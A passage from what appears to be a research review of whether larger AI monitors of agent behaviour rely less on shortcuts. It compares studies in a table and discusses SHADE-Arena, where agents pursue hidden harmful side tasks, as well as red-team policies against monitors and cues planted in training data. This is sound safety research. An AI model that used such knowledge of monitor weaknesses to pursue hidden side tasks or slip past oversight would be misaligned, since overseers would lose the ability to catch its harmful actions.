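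Some shortcuts also work in more than one environment. In SHADE-Arena, misbehaving agents pursue a harmful side task alongside their main one. A monitor could flag any run in which the agent does something unrelated to its main task. This would catch many side tasks in banking, programming and office work, but it would also flag an agent that harmlessly checked the free disk space. A large monitor might be better at spotting unrelated actions, so its high score could partly come from applying this shortcut more skilfully.

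### How well the studies match their models

The studies also differ in how far they isolate size. All of them include at least one comparison within a model family, but they control other differences to varying degrees:

| Study | Source of the cue or difficulty | Same task-specific training | Thresholds | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Examples in the prompt | None given | Not matched | Rises with size in most cases |
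| Yuan and colleagues | Overlapping words in the test | None given | Not matched | Differs by size and prompt |
| Zhou and colleagues | Planted in training data | Yes | Not matched | Differs by size and dataset |
| Howe and colleagues | Attack on each item | Yes | Not matched | Nearly equal on some tasks |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | Added to the answers | None given | None, since judges choose between answers | Usually higher for larger judges |
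| Deliberative monitors | New environments | Yes | Covers false-positive rates up to 20% | Not matched |

The deliberative monitors are the only ones here that judge agents' work, and their measure doesn't depend on a single threshold. But the researchers didn't isolate a cue, while Zhou and colleagues isolated one only in reviews and other short texts. We can't tell from the two results together how a large monitor would react to a cue in an agent's transcript.

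### Tests of monitors trained with reinforcement learning

Of the four kinds of test, only the held-out test seems to have been run on different sizes of agent monitor trained with reinforcement learning. It compared Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in new environments, so it covers only two sizes from one family. The broader comparison of four families used monitors trained by imitation alone.

No published study appears to compare such monitors by size using contrast sets, paraphrases or red-team policies, though work in this area is recent and one may exist. Zhang and colleagues used 35 pairs of identical actions to test whether a record of the user's permission helped a monitor, but not whether a larger monitor needed that record less. Pinneri and Louizos compared sizes on paraphrases, but their guards judged single chatbot answers. METR's red-team tests compared prompted monitors of different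 capability.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* tests 22 prompted models on matched harmful and harmless responses, but it trains only one size of model, with 4 billion parameters, using labelled examples and no reinforcement learning. It therefore doesn't show whether smaller trained monitors rely on shortcuts more than larger ones. The trained model improved mainly on misbehaviour similar to its training data. A larger model trained on the same examples might have generalised better, or it might have learned the same narrow patterns more accurately.
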